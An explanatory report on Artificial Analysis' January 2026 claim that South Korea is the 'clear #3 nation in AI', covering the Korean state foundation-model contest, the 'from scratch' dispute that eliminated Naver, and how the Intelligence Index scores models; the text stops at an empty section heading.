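# South Korea as the "clear #3 nation in AI": the Artificial Analysis ranking of January 2026 and what followed

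## The claim, who made it and the terms it uses

In January 2026 Artificial Analysis called South Korea the "clear #3 nation in AI", behind the United States and China. Artificial Analysis is a private firm in San Francisco that tests AI models and publishes comparisons of their ability, speed and price. It made the claim in a social media post with a chart, about a week after the South Korean government announced the first results of its national foundation model project, a staged contest to build home-grown AI models. The firm gave the contest some of the credit. Artificial Analysis calls the project the Korean National Sovereign AI Initiative; Koreans call it Dokpamo for short. The claim concerned language models, the systems that read and write text and computer code and that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. It did not cover chips, data centres, researchers, investment or the use that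 firms and households make of AI, all of which a study of national power in AI would also have to count.

### The company behind the ranking

Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron, both former consultants, started Artificial Analysis in 2023 as a side project. Hill-Smith was then building a program to help lawyers with research. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview with both founders, he recalled that for almost every part of the program he had to work out which model was accurate, fast and cheap enough. Developers published test results for their own models, but each prompted its model differently. In Hill-Smith's example, Google got Gemini 1.0 Ultra to outscore OpenAI's GPT-4 on a test of general knowledge by giving it 32 worked examples first. The founders concluded that they had to run the tests themselves, in the same way for every model. Their website opened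 in January 2024, and two years later the company had just over 20 staff.

Artificial Analysis' best-known product is the Intelligence Index, which averages a language model's results on several tests into a single score. Anyone can read the index for free. Artificial Analysis earns its money from businesses that want help choosing models and from AI companies that pay for private tests of their own products. Its price list, *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, has a plan for small organisations at $417 a month per user and custom prices for large ones. In its year-end report, Artificial Analysis (2025) also advertised "AI Launch Support", which offers companies launching an AI product performance figures, "brand assets, and independent validation".

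So the firm sells services to the kind of company it ranks, but its rules bar developers from paying for a listing, a result or a change of method. Under what the founders call a mystery shopper policy, staff also repeat the tests through accounts that developers cannot trace to the firm, in case a developer has supplied a better model for testing than the public gets. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that no developer had objected, since each wants to be sure that its rivals cannot cheat either.

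These protections are sensible for a score, but they do less for a claim about a country. That claim depends on judgements about which models to count and what to call the result, which repeated testing can't check. The company includes LG AI in its list of organisations that have publicly cited its work, though the list doesn't show who pays the company. Kim Mi-jeong (2026) reported in *Korea's AI Strengths Are Open Weights and Manufacturing* that Cameron later spoke at LG Science Park, the LG group's research campus in Seoul, where he advised South Korea to pursue models for particular industries while it kept strengthening its general-purpose AI. This is ordinary for an industry analyst, but it shows that the company advises Korean developers and appears as their guest, as well as testing their models.

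Artificial Analysis' *The benchmark of AI* lists eight backers, including the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross; Adam D'Angelo, who founded the question-and-answer site Quora; and Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Standout, a recruitment site and a weak source for such figures, the company has raised $3.5 million in total, and several of its backers have links to Meta, OpenAI and Amazon. Artificial Analysis tests models from all three. Shawn Wang, the host of the Latent Space interview, is another backer, so his podcast's notes may not be impartial when they describe the company as "the independent gold standard for AI benchmarking".

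The backer with a Korean connection is Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, DeepLearning.AI's explanation of the index for general readers, discloses that Ng "has an investment in Artificial Analysis". Ng had also agreed in 2024 to advise South Korea's National AI Committee at the request of Yoon Suk Yeol, then president, as Ng wrote in *An Asian AI Hub-in-the-Making*. The connection is thin, because he agreed to advise an earlier government more than a year before the ranking, and a small stake in a company is weak evidence of influence over its posts. Still, readers of the ranking had no easy way to know that an investor in Artificial Analysis had also agreed to advise the South Korean state.

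### The vocabulary of the ranking

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In response, Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search engine, released a foundation model called HyperCLOVA X, and the electronics group LG released one called EXAONE, as Rajiv Kumar and Yihwan Cho recount in The Diplomat's *South Korea’s Sovereign AI Gambit*.

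A frontier model is one that is among the most capable in the world at the time. Companies use the term more loosely. In July 2025 the Korean start-up Upstage announced that Artificial Analysis had named its Solar Pro 2 a frontier model, the first from South Korea, according to Asia Business Daily's *Registered as a Global Frontier Model by Artificial Analysis... First in Korea*. By the stricter definition, South Korea had no frontier model when it became the "clear #3". In January 2026 LG's K-EXAONE, then the highest-scoring Korean model, scored 32 on the Intelligence Index, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 51.

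Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until its output is good. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes those numbers so that anyone can download and run it. The Korea Times (2026) reported that K-EXAONE, an open-weight model, ranked seventh in the world among such models in January 2026, in a top ten that also included six Chinese and three American models. GPT-5.2 is a closed model, available only through services that OpenAI controls. Because the leading American developers keep their best models closed, a Korean model will usually rank higher among open-weight models than among all models, and readers cannot always tell from a headline which ranking it refers to.

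Two numbers describe a model's size. Total parameters are all the trained numbers in the model, and active parameters are the ones it uses for each piece of text it processes. Many recent models have fewer active parameters than total ones because they consist of specialised blocks and use only a few at a time. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, has 671 billion total parameters, of which 37 billion, or about 5.5%, are active. The total largely determines how much memory the model needs, and the active number largely determines how much computation each piece of text takes. Neither number measures ability, although the founders of Artificial Analysis told Latent Space that accuracy on their test of factual knowledge tends to rise with total parameters and not with active ones.

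For the purposes of the contest, sovereign AI is AI that a country can train, change and run without depending on a foreign supplier. Korean officials often use the term more broadly. Kumar and Cho describe a Korean usage that covers the whole chain of production, from semiconductors and electric power through data centres to the services people use. Herald Business separates the official economic motive, to offer the world an alternative to American and Chinese foundation models, from the security motive, to keep sensitive data in the country. Advocates also made a cultural argument. Some early American models used the name "Sea of Japan" for what Koreans call the "East Sea", which advocates took as a sign that a foreign model would never quite share Korea's point of view.

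The idea's most prominent Korean advocate worked for Naver, and critics at the time dismissed the idea as "marketing jargon" for a company with a Korean model to sell. Kumar and Cho add that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also endorsed it, and that chipmakers stood to gain most from governments rushing to buy processors. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, takes the idea more seriously, arguing that only a model trained by its owner and run on the owner's own processors fully removes the worry about dependence. It calls South Korea "the clear leader in sovereign AI".

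Events in 2026 gave the advocates a stronger argument than the one about the name of a sea. In June the United States placed an export control on Mythos 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic. The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026) reported that a senior Korean official warned afterwards that such controls could return at any time. A home-grown model would protect the country against that risk, but the processors that train and run the models would still come largely from abroad. The government's own planners concede that South Korea depends heavily on foreign suppliers for system semiconductors, the chips that calculate, although Korean firms lead the world in memory chips.

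### Why third place mattered in Seoul

The South Korean government was already aiming for this position. In April 2024, under President Yoon, it set up a council of officials and business people to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, according to Smart City Korea's *Government launches ‘AI Strategy Highest Level Council’* (2024). Lee Jae-myung, who became president in June 2025, kept the goal and added a national investment plan of 100 trillion won (about $75 billion), which he had promised in his campaign. Since the United States and China firmly hold the first two places, aiming for the top three means aiming for third, and a Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs briefing on the Korean market describes Lee's ambition as becoming the third AI power alongside them.

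In July 2025, before Artificial Analysis had ranked any country, Asia Business Daily's *Korean Models Stand Out in the Era of Sovereign AI* presented LG's and Upstage's good scores from the company as a "positive signal" for the top-three goal. In December 2025 the president's AI secretary said in an interview that South Korea was in a "third group" with the United Kingdom and France, and that the government's forthcoming action plan should lift it to an undisputed third place, Asia Business Daily reported. About six weeks later Artificial Analysis, an American company, called South Korea the "clear #3", which nearly matched the wording of the government's target. The similarity doesn't prove coordination, since a company that publishes rankings has its own reasons to call a position "clear", but it does explain why a social media post became an event in Korean politics.

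The national AI strategy council's *Republic of Korea AI Action Plan* (2026), which appeared in February, a month after the ranking, treats a place among the top three as a goal not yet reached. It sets out 99 tasks and 326 recommendations to government departments. One recommendation sets a target of reaching the top three in AI technology by 2030. Another calls for at least 50,000 advanced processors by the end of 2028, though the council says even this number falls short of what a top-three country needs. The council also describes the American and Chinese lead as overwhelming and doubts that South Korea can catch up by the usual methods. The council and Artificial Analysis could both be right, because the council was writing about the whole of AI, including chips, data, talent and industry, while Artificial Analysis was writing about models.

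Foreign rankings themselves became a matter of government policy. Jang Yu-mi (2026) reported in *Korean Models Left Out Again* that by June 2026 the government was preparing to collect the results of Korean models and send them to evaluators abroad, after Stanford University's AI Index had repeatedly left such models out. This can be defended as correcting an error, but one would also expect it from a government that has staked a good deal on the country's ranking.

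Ha Jung-woo was the president's senior secretary for AI in January 2026, the first person to hold such a post. He had previously run the AI Innovation Center at Naver's cloud business, and critics had described his case for sovereign AI as marketing. Ha argues that AI may become the main tool of a new imperialism, in which powerful countries dominate the data and industries of others, and that South Korea could offer a "third way" to states wary of both Washington and Beijing. *S. Korea finally takes first step toward AI data center*, an editorial on Daum, described his job as leading the top-three goal and managing the 100 trillion won. He later left the president's office, and in August 2026 he returned to government as standing vice chairman of the national AI strategy council, with the rank of minister.

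Bae Kyung-hoon heads the Ministry of Science and ICT, which runs the contest. He came from LG AI Research, where he led the development of LG's foundation models. By August 2026 he was also deputy prime minister, according to Money Today (2026).

President Lee had thus handed AI policy to the people who had led the country's two largest language-model projects. Both knew first-hand what it takes to train a large model, a clear advantage for a government in a hurry. Founders of smaller companies feared that public money would go to Naver and LG. Many also thought the race to build the largest models was already lost, and wanted support instead for specialised products in fields such as medicine and law, which they could build cheaply on American models. The government replied that a national model would be a public good, an "AI highway" open to every start-up.

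Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reported that on 15 January 2026 the science ministry placed LG AI Research first in the contest and dropped Naver Cloud for failing the project's sovereignty requirement. Naver's exit is hard to reconcile with a plan to favour both companies. The worry about favouritism towards LG remains, because LG's former research chief led the ministry that ran the contest.

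## The state contest and its first cut, June 2025 to January 2026

The contest to which Artificial Analysis gave some of the credit opened on 20 June 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works* reported that the science ministry and three public agencies that day invited Korean companies and research institutes to apply for help in building a foundation model. Lee Jae-myung's government launched the contest, but an official of the National AI Committee had presented the plan in February 2025, before Lee became president, as the "World Best Large Language Model" project.

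The ministry would pick up to five "elite teams", review them about every six months and drop one each time until two remained. It later scheduled the final choice for the end of 2026, with support for the two winners through 2027. Each team had to include university students and explain what its model would do for the country. Teams could choose their own methods but had to aim for at least 95% of the performance of global models released in the previous six months, so the standard would rise as stronger American or Chinese models came out.

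The 95% target is loose. The ministry's English announcement, as quoted in the American Ceramic Society Bulletin's *AI with national nuances*, referred only to "leading global models", and in the end each team named the foreign model it wanted to match. A team could reach 95% of the performance of an open-weight Chinese model and still be far behind the best closed American one.

The call for proposals also contained the clause under which Naver later lost its place. Koreans soon shortened the clause to "from scratch". It required each team to do everything itself, from designing the model to pre-training it. A team could not submit a derivative made by fine-tuning a foreign model, and it had to avoid licensing problems with anyone else's model. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns from trillions of words. Fine-tuning adjusts an already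 trained model.

### Fifteen applicants, five teams

Fifteen consortia had applied when the call closed on 21 July, according to AI Matters' *South Korea's AI Ambitions Intensify*. They included nearly every large Korean technology company with a language model, along with medical AI firms, start-ups and the science university KAIST. Ten remained after a document review, and the ministry then heard presentations. On 4 August it announced the five winners: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, the mobile carrier SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, which belongs to the games company NCSoft.

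KAIST, the messaging company Kakao, the carrier KT, Konan Technology and the small start-up Motif Technologies reached the last ten but did not advance. DigitalToday's *Govt launches repechage for sovereign AI foundation model project after first review* later reported that people in the industry thought Kakao's partnership with OpenAI was a poor fit for a project about independence.

Each winner led a group of partners, which the Asia Business Daily's *Naver, SKT, LG, NC, Upstage Selected as "National AI" Teams* listed in full. Upstage partnered with start-ups in law, medicine and translation. SK Telecom's group included the games company Krafton and the chip designer Rebellions, and LG's included another chip designer, FuriosaAI. NC AI's partners included ETRI, a state research institute, and several industrial companies. Naver Cloud joined with five universities and Twelve Labs, a company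 that works on video. Naver Cloud proposed an "omni" model, a single system that would understand and produce text, images, sound and video.

The ministry gave high marks to plans that went beyond text in this way. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) reported that the ministry also praised all five teams because, in its words, they "seek to build foundation models from scratch". Five months later, going beyond text and building from scratch turned out to conflict.

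### What the state paid for

Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, put the total public budget at about $350 million, which they call a rounding error compared with American developers' spending. The government allocated 200 billion won for 2025, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development*. The money went to computing power, data and researchers.

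Computing power was the largest expense. The ministry rented graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that train AI models, and lent them to the teams. LG, Upstage and NC AI could each have 512 of Nvidia's B200s or 1,024 of its older H100s, giving the three a combined equivalent of about 3,000 H100s. Renting 1,000 GPUs for one team in the second half of 2025 cost 31 billion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Only the Top 2 Will Survive*.

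The ministry rented these GPUs from SK Telecom and Naver, two of the five contestants, to supply the other three. As suppliers, the two companies got no GPUs from the project and would not become eligible for them until the second half of 2026, by which time Naver had left the contest.

The ministry planned a joint data purchase worth 10 billion won for all five teams, plus broadcast and video material worth 20 billion won. Each team also got 2.8 billion won, about $2 million, to build a collection suited to its own model. Kan and colleagues estimate total data spending at about $45 million, most of it paid to Korean companies for books, news articles and broadcasts. This may be the hardest part of the programme for a single company to copy, since a start-up could more easily rent processors than license a national broadcaster's archive.

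The government offered to pay up to 2 billion won a year, about $1.4 million, towards the cost of recruiting a team of researchers from abroad, but only Upstage asked for the money.

### The five models

The teams received their "K-AI" emblems at a ceremony on 9 September, and the ministry planned the first evaluation for December. On 20 November it told them that the evaluation had moved to January, according to The Korea Times' *Gov’t to conduct 1st evaluation of national AI foundation model project* (2025). The teams showed their models to the public on 30 December at COEX, a convention centre in Seoul, after about four months of work. LG's Lee Jin-sik, who led the development of K-EXAONE, said in The Korea Times' *LG's K-EXAONE delivers top benchmark results* that his team had used only about half of its training data because time and equipment were limited.

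| Team | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K1 | 519 billion | 33 billion |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE | 236 billion | about 23 billion |
| Upstage | Solar Open 100B | 102 billion | 12 billion |
| NC AI | VAETKI | over 100 billion | 11 billion |
| Naver Cloud | HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | about 32 billion | all |
| Naver Cloud | HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni | about 8 billion | all |

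SK Telecom had by far the largest model. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes it as trained from scratch. According to DigitalToday, the company reported that on one test the model reached 109% of the score of DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model, in English and 110% in Korean. The figures for NC AI's VAETKI are less certain because they come from the blogger naakjii's summary of the event, though NC AI's partner ETRI also described a model of about 100 billion parameters.

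While the other contestants concentrated on large language models, Naver released two much smaller models that could handle more than text. The 32B Think model takes in text, images and video and answers in text. The 8B Omni model takes in and produces text, images and sound, and Naver (2025) presented it as the country's first foundation model built from the start to handle all three.

### The accusation against Upstage

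Two days after the presentation, on 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun accused Upstage of copying its model. Ko ran Sionic AI, one of the fifteen original applicants, which had not made the last ten. He wrote that Solar Open derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. If he was right, Upstage had broken the from-scratch clause. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reported that his main evidence was a 96.8% similarity between certain parameters of the two models.

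The parameters in question belong to the models' normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through a network within a manageable range. Cosine similarity is a common measure of how alike two lists of parameters are. It multiplies the numbers in the same positions, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the lists' geometric lengths, so two lists pointing in the same direction score 1. The lists (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although the small differences within them do not match. Any two lists of positive numbers close to a common value will score about as high. Developers usually set normalisation parameters to 1 before training, and these parameters tend to stay positive afterwards, so a high score is weak evidence of copying.

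Upstage called a public meeting in Seoul for the next day and opened its full training records, which are much better evidence of a model's origin. Ko apologised for the confusion. DigitalToday reported that Upstage conceded a smaller point, that it had used some open-source code from Hugging Face in the software that runs its model, and corrected the licence notice. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, took the episode as a sign of the Korean AI community's "self-correction", according to DigitalToday. The ministry put Upstage's model through an additional check before the evaluation.

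### Naver's borrowed encoders

Within days other developers made a similar charge against Naver, and this one proved correct. They compared part of Naver's 32B model with part of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, and found high cosine similarity and high Pearson correlation. Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average before comparing, so it isn't high merely because the numbers cluster around a common value. For the two short lists above, it is −0.5. Naver did not dispute the finding and said it had used Qwen's vision encoder on purpose.

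Software cuts text into short pieces called tokens, and a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. An encoder is a separate neural network that turns a picture or a recording into lists of numbers that the language model can process in the same way. Naver's technical report *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes an encoder that divides an image into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. A thin connecting layer converts those lists to the length that the language model uses, and the model then processes words and picture together as one sequence.

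The vision encoder in the 32B model came from Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model that handles images. The smaller model had the same kind of vision encoder and an audio encoder, which Kan and colleagues also trace to Qwen. According to *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), that audio encoder began as a copy of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Under the Korean rule, Alibaba's audio encoder would therefore not have counted as trained from scratch either. The public argument was about encoders, but the same report also lists two other components that Naver adopted already trained. They turn images and speech into tokens so that the model can produce pictures and sound as well as understand them.

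Naver defended its choice of vision encoder by comparing the encoder to an optic nerve, which only carries signals to the brain, and the language model to the brain itself. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*, the company called the choice "a high-level engineering decision" that made the whole system more stable, and pointed to vision technology of its own. A day later, it told the newspaper that it could replace the encoder with its own as it developed the model further.

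Much of this is fair, since Naver did train the language model itself, using 6 trillion tokens in the first of four stages alone. But the optic nerve is a poor comparison, because an encoder also helps determine which parts of a picture matter. Naver's own results show how much can depend on the encoder. The company tested its 32B model on the mathematics papers of the 2026 Korean university entrance exam, providing images for problems where diagrams were vital. The model scored between 89 and 92 out of 100, above the estimated marks for the top 4% of candidates. A language model that couldn't interpret the diagrams would be very unlikely to score that high.

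It is uncertain how much of the model Naver borrowed. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* reported that unnamed industry sources put the encoder at about 12% of the 32B model's parameters, while Naver called the encoder's share minor.

### The result of 15 January 2026

The ministry announced the results on Thursday 15 January, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). DigitalToday reported that standard benchmark tests were worth 40 points, evaluation by a panel of ten outside experts 35, and evaluation by users 25.

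The benchmark points had three parts. Tests from the National Information Society Agency, a state agency, counted for 10 points and covered mathematics, knowledge, long texts and safety. Thirteen internationally known tests, the same for every team, counted for 20. The last 10 points came from five tests that compared each team's model with the foreign model the team had chosen as its target. LG and Upstage both got full marks on these five tests.

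The experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs. The ministry had said in June that the public would help judge the models, but the users were 49 specialists, including heads of AI start-ups. They tried out websites built on the models and judged how useful and cheap to run they were.

LG came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7 for the five teams. It scored 33.6 of the 40 points for benchmarks, 31.6 of the 35 from experts and all 25 from users. The published averages imply that LG was about 3 points above the average on the benchmarks, 3 with the experts and 4 with the users, so its widest margin came from the smallest part of the score. LG also had or shared the best score in each of the three sets of benchmarks, and it came top in ten of the thirteen common tests. These results give little support to the suspicion that LG came first through favouritism.

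The same figures are weaker evidence of how close the Korean models had come to the best in the world. According to Inven Global's translated transcript of the briefing, Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that some teams, including LG, had exceeded 100% of the performance of their target models, but that a gap to the leading frontier models remained. LG had thus beaten the 95% target against the model it had picked. On the Intelligence Index, which the teams did not choose, K-EXAONE would have fallen far short of that target against GPT-5.2.

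The ministry eliminated NC AI because its benchmark score fell below the threshold, and Kan and colleagues write that it finished last overall. Under the original plan, the other four teams would have advanced. But the ministry also eliminated Naver, whose scores were high enough, because its model did not meet the independence requirement. The ministry did not publish the other teams' totals, saying it wanted to avoid harming the companies, so outsiders cannot tell how well Naver did.

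### What "from scratch" came to mean

A week before the results, the ministry had admitted that it had no specific criteria for "from scratch". An official told the Asia Business Daily that where an AI model begins "is an abstract concept with varying opinions", and that no global standard existed. By 15 January the ministry had a criterion. A team could use other people's open-source designs, but it had to reset the weights (parameters) and retrain them itself.

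The ministry presented this as the technical part of a wider test of independence. The policy part required a team to be able to develop and run its model in any situation without outside interference, and the ethical part required it to respect licences and credit its sources. The case against Naver was based on the weights. Ryu accepted that the company had no licensing problem, and its technical report had named the encoders.

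Ryu was partly wrong when he said, according to Inven Global's transcript, that Naver had used the encoders' weights "in a frozen state", meaning unchanged during training. Naver reported that it kept the audio encoder frozen but continued training the vision encoder to recognise Korean landmarks and read dense Korean text. Naver had therefore done more work on the vision encoder than the briefing suggested, but it still failed the ministry's criterion because it had started from Alibaba's weights and never reset them.

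The call for proposals had ruled out derivatives made by fine-tuning a foreign model, and Choi Byung-ho of Korea University thought that Naver's model was unlikely to qualify on a strict reading. But the wording does not clearly cover a model whose main part is original but whose encoder is not. Kan and colleagues argue that the government settled the point only after the teams had submitted their models. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), Ryu replied that the guidelines had contained examples, the ministry had held information sessions, and Naver had never asked.

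On 7 January a ministry official said that the evaluation would take the controversy into account. Naver then sent a written explanation, but the ministry disregarded it, saying the evaluation was already under way. Considering the accusation but not the reply was another weakness in the procedure, though the reply would probably have changed little, because Naver did not deny using the weights.

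The deeper disagreement was over what independence is for. Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, argued in DigitalToday's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* that a country need not build every part of a model if it has the right and the ability to change the model and run it freely. Naver's model did well by that standard. Naver already had the Qwen weights and, by Ryu's own account, a valid licence to use them, though Alibaba might change the terms for Qwen in the future.

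Ryu gave a different reason for the rule. He said the project existed to give Korean companies experience designing and training a model from scratch, and that a team that took over finished weights was "free-riding on someone else's training experience". On this view, the model is partly a way to train engineers, so it does not matter whether the borrowed part is legal, small or easy to replace.

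This is a reasonable aim for an industrial policy, and probably a better defence of the decision than the appeal to national security. But in August the ministry had encouraged the teams to go beyond text, and only Naver presented a model that handled both images and sound. The other teams had much less need to borrow an encoder, so the rule affected Naver most.

Naver's later work partly supports its claim that it could have managed without Qwen. In June 2026, Naver presented its own vision encoder, HyperCLOVA X CLIP, in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026). It describes the work as a continuation of its research after the two contest models, which suggests that in January it had the skill to make a replacement but perhaps did not have one ready.

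Ryu said the ministry had checked the other four teams' reports and found that they had designed their models and trained the weights themselves. Experts had criticised Upstage and SK Telecom over how they credited earlier work, but treated this as an ethical lapse that did not affect whether a team passed. He also promised clearer rules for the second round, with marks based on how much of the training a team had done itself. Under such a scale, Naver might have lost points in January but stayed in the contest. DigitalToday reported that Bae later defended the technological sovereignty standard on Facebook, while acknowledging complaints that it was too strict.

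### The replacement team

The ministry had eliminated two teams instead of one, leaving three for a round it had designed for four, so it decided to add another. Any capable company could apply, including the two just eliminated, and the one chosen would get the same GPUs, data and development time as the rest. When a journalist asked whether this was fair, Ryu answered that the aim was to let as many companies as possible use the GPUs and learn from the work. He said the ministry might share the resources among the remaining three if nobody suitable applied.

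By 18 January, three large companies, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao, had said they were not considering another attempt, according to the Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). People in the industry thought a second public failure would damage a company's reputation more than the support was worth. By trying again, Naver would also have accepted in practice that its first model had not been independent enough.

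DigitalToday's *Additional call for Dokpamoh project receives applications* reported that the call ran from 23 January to 12 February and drew two start-ups, Motif Technologies and Trillion Labs. The ministry chose Motif on 20 February, citing its "high level of technological internalization", according to the Asia Business Daily's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call*. In February 2025, Motif had split off from Moreh, a Korean company that makes software for running AI systems, and the ministry had turned Motif down that August.

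The other three teams had already started on their next models, because the ministry did not want to pay for idle rented processors. They were to work from January to June. The ministry moved the second evaluation to about the beginning of August to give Motif the same amount of time, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Motif And Trillion Labs Apply For Additional Call For 'National AI' Project*.

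## How the Intelligence Index works and how its versions differ

South Korea's ranking used version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis introduced in January 2026, the month of the contest's first cut, and used until June. Version 4.0 measures different things from its predecessor, version 3.0, although both run from 0 to 100 and their scores therefore look alike.

### From answers to a single number

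Artificial Analysis gives every model the same instructions, without worked examples. It also sets each model's temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The temperature is 0 for models that answer immediately and 0.6 for reasoning models, which write out their working first, unless the developer recommends another value.

On most tests, a model's score is the share of its attempts that succeed. Artificial Analysis repeats many of the smaller tests to reduce the effect of luck, and it averages the results instead of counting only the best one. In version 5.0, for example, a model tries 40 physics problems five times each, so 80 successes in 200 attempts give a score of 40%.

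The grading method depends on the kind of answer. Programs grade work that can be checked automatically. On Terminal-Bench, for example, a model carries out jobs by typing commands to a computer, and it must pass every check to get credit for a job. For short written answers, a second language model compares the response with the correct one. A business report or a set of slides has no single correct version, so AI judges compare two models' work on the same task and pick the better one. Artificial Analysis turns the wins and losses into ratings using the Elo system, which comes from chess.

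Artificial Analysis has to convert Elo ratings, which are not percentages, to the scale of the other tests. For AA-Briefcase, its own test of long office projects, it subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a rating of 1812, which becomes 0.656, or 65.6 on that scale. The company freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so that models added later don't change it.

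The index is then a weighted average:

Index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the model's score on one test, from 0 to 100, and each w is that test's weight. The weights add up to 1. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 0.15 in version 5.0, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's score of 65.6 on that test adds 9.8 points to its total.

The AI judges come from companies whose models the index ranks, which raises a concern about bias. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses panels of judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce bias towards any one family of models. But in four other tests, which together account for 45% of the version 5.0 score, the only AI judge is an OpenAI model. That judge mostly checks answers against a key or a list of criteria, which leaves little room for subjective judgment. An Anthropic model led the index when version 5.0 came out.

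### Version 4.0

Version 4.0 had ten tests in four equally weighted categories. Two of the categories relied heavily on agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

| Category (25% each) | Test | The model's task |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA | Produce documents, slides and spreadsheets for tasks from 44 occupations |
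| Agents | τ²-Bench Telecom | Help a simulated phone customer in 114 support cases |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | Complete 44 jobs by typing commands to a computer |
| Coding | SciCode | Write Python programs for scientific problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer 6,000 factual questions, or decline to answer |
| General | AA-LCR | Answer 100 questions, each about roughly 100,000 tokens of documents |
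| General | IFBench | Follow exact instructions in 294 cases |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | Answer 2,158 very hard academic questions |
| Scientific reasoning | GPQA Diamond | Answer 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry |
| Scientific reasoning | CritPt | Solve 70 research-level physics problems |

Artificial Analysis added GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt. To make room, it dropped MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions across many subjects; AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition; and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. VentureBeat reported that AI companies had long cited all three in their marketing, and that the leading models had become too good for such tests to distinguish between them. The new tests were far harder. The best model on CritPt, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, solved 11.5% of the problems.

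OpenAI wrote the tasks behind GDPval-AA, and its GPT-5.2 also came first on that test. This is less troubling because OpenAI did not grade the work. In January, a Google model did so by comparing anonymized submissions in pairs.

AA-Omniscience shows how much a scoring detail can matter. Half of its 12.5% weight went to accuracy and half to avoiding hallucination, which means giving a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The hallucination rate counts only questions the model didn't answer correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 88%, so it earned 3.4 index points for accuracy and 0.75 for avoiding hallucination. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 43% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 58%, so it earned 2.7 and 2.6, a total more than one point higher than Gemini's.

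The last step is to average the four category scores with equal weights. Suppose a hypothetical Model A scores 60 for agents, 40 for coding, 50 in the general category and 30 for scientific reasoning. Its index score is 15 + 10 + 12.5 + 7.5 = 45. A hypothetical Model B scores 40, 44, 56 and 42 in the same categories, so its index score is 45.5. Model B ranks higher even though Model A leads by 20 points for agents.

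### One unchanged model at 44 and at 24

On 30 December 2025, Artificial Analysis listed HyperCLOVA X SEED Think, the 32-billion-parameter model that Naver had entered in the contest. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Inference AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark* reported its score as 44, with GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro tied for first at 73. Dataconomy's *HyperCLOVA X SEED Think (32B)* later reported a score of 24 for the same, unchanged model. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests, which also lowered GPT-5.2's score from 73 to 51.

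The model's results on individual tests help explain the fall. Opper's *HyperCLOVA X SEED Think (32B)*, a page on a service that provides access to AI models, lists 79% on MMLU-Pro, 63% on LiveCodeBench and 59% on AIME 2025. These were among the Naver model's better results, averaging 67%, but version 4.0 dropped all three tests and added three on which even the leading models did poorly. The model also scored 87% on τ²-Bench Telecom, but only 14% on long documents, 12% on Terminal-Bench Hard and 6% on Humanity's Last Exam. Opper also lists a third total for the model, 11.4, under a later version that the page doesn't number.

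GPT-5.2 lost 22 points and Naver's model lost 20, so subtracting about 20 points from their old scores would roughly correct for the change. But Naver's score also fell from 60% to 47% of GPT-5.2's. The gap between them therefore narrowed slightly in points but widened considerably in percentage terms, although neither model had changed. The contest's target of 95% of a foreign model's performance was a percentage of this kind, so its meaning would also depend on the tests chosen.

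LG's models also show why only scores from the same version can be used to judge whether one model is better than another. In December, EXAONE 4.0 scored 43 under version 3.0, and in January the newer and much larger K-EXAONE scored 32 under version 4.0. Comparing these scores directly would suggest that LG's AI had become worse over half a year.

### From version 4.1 to version 5.0

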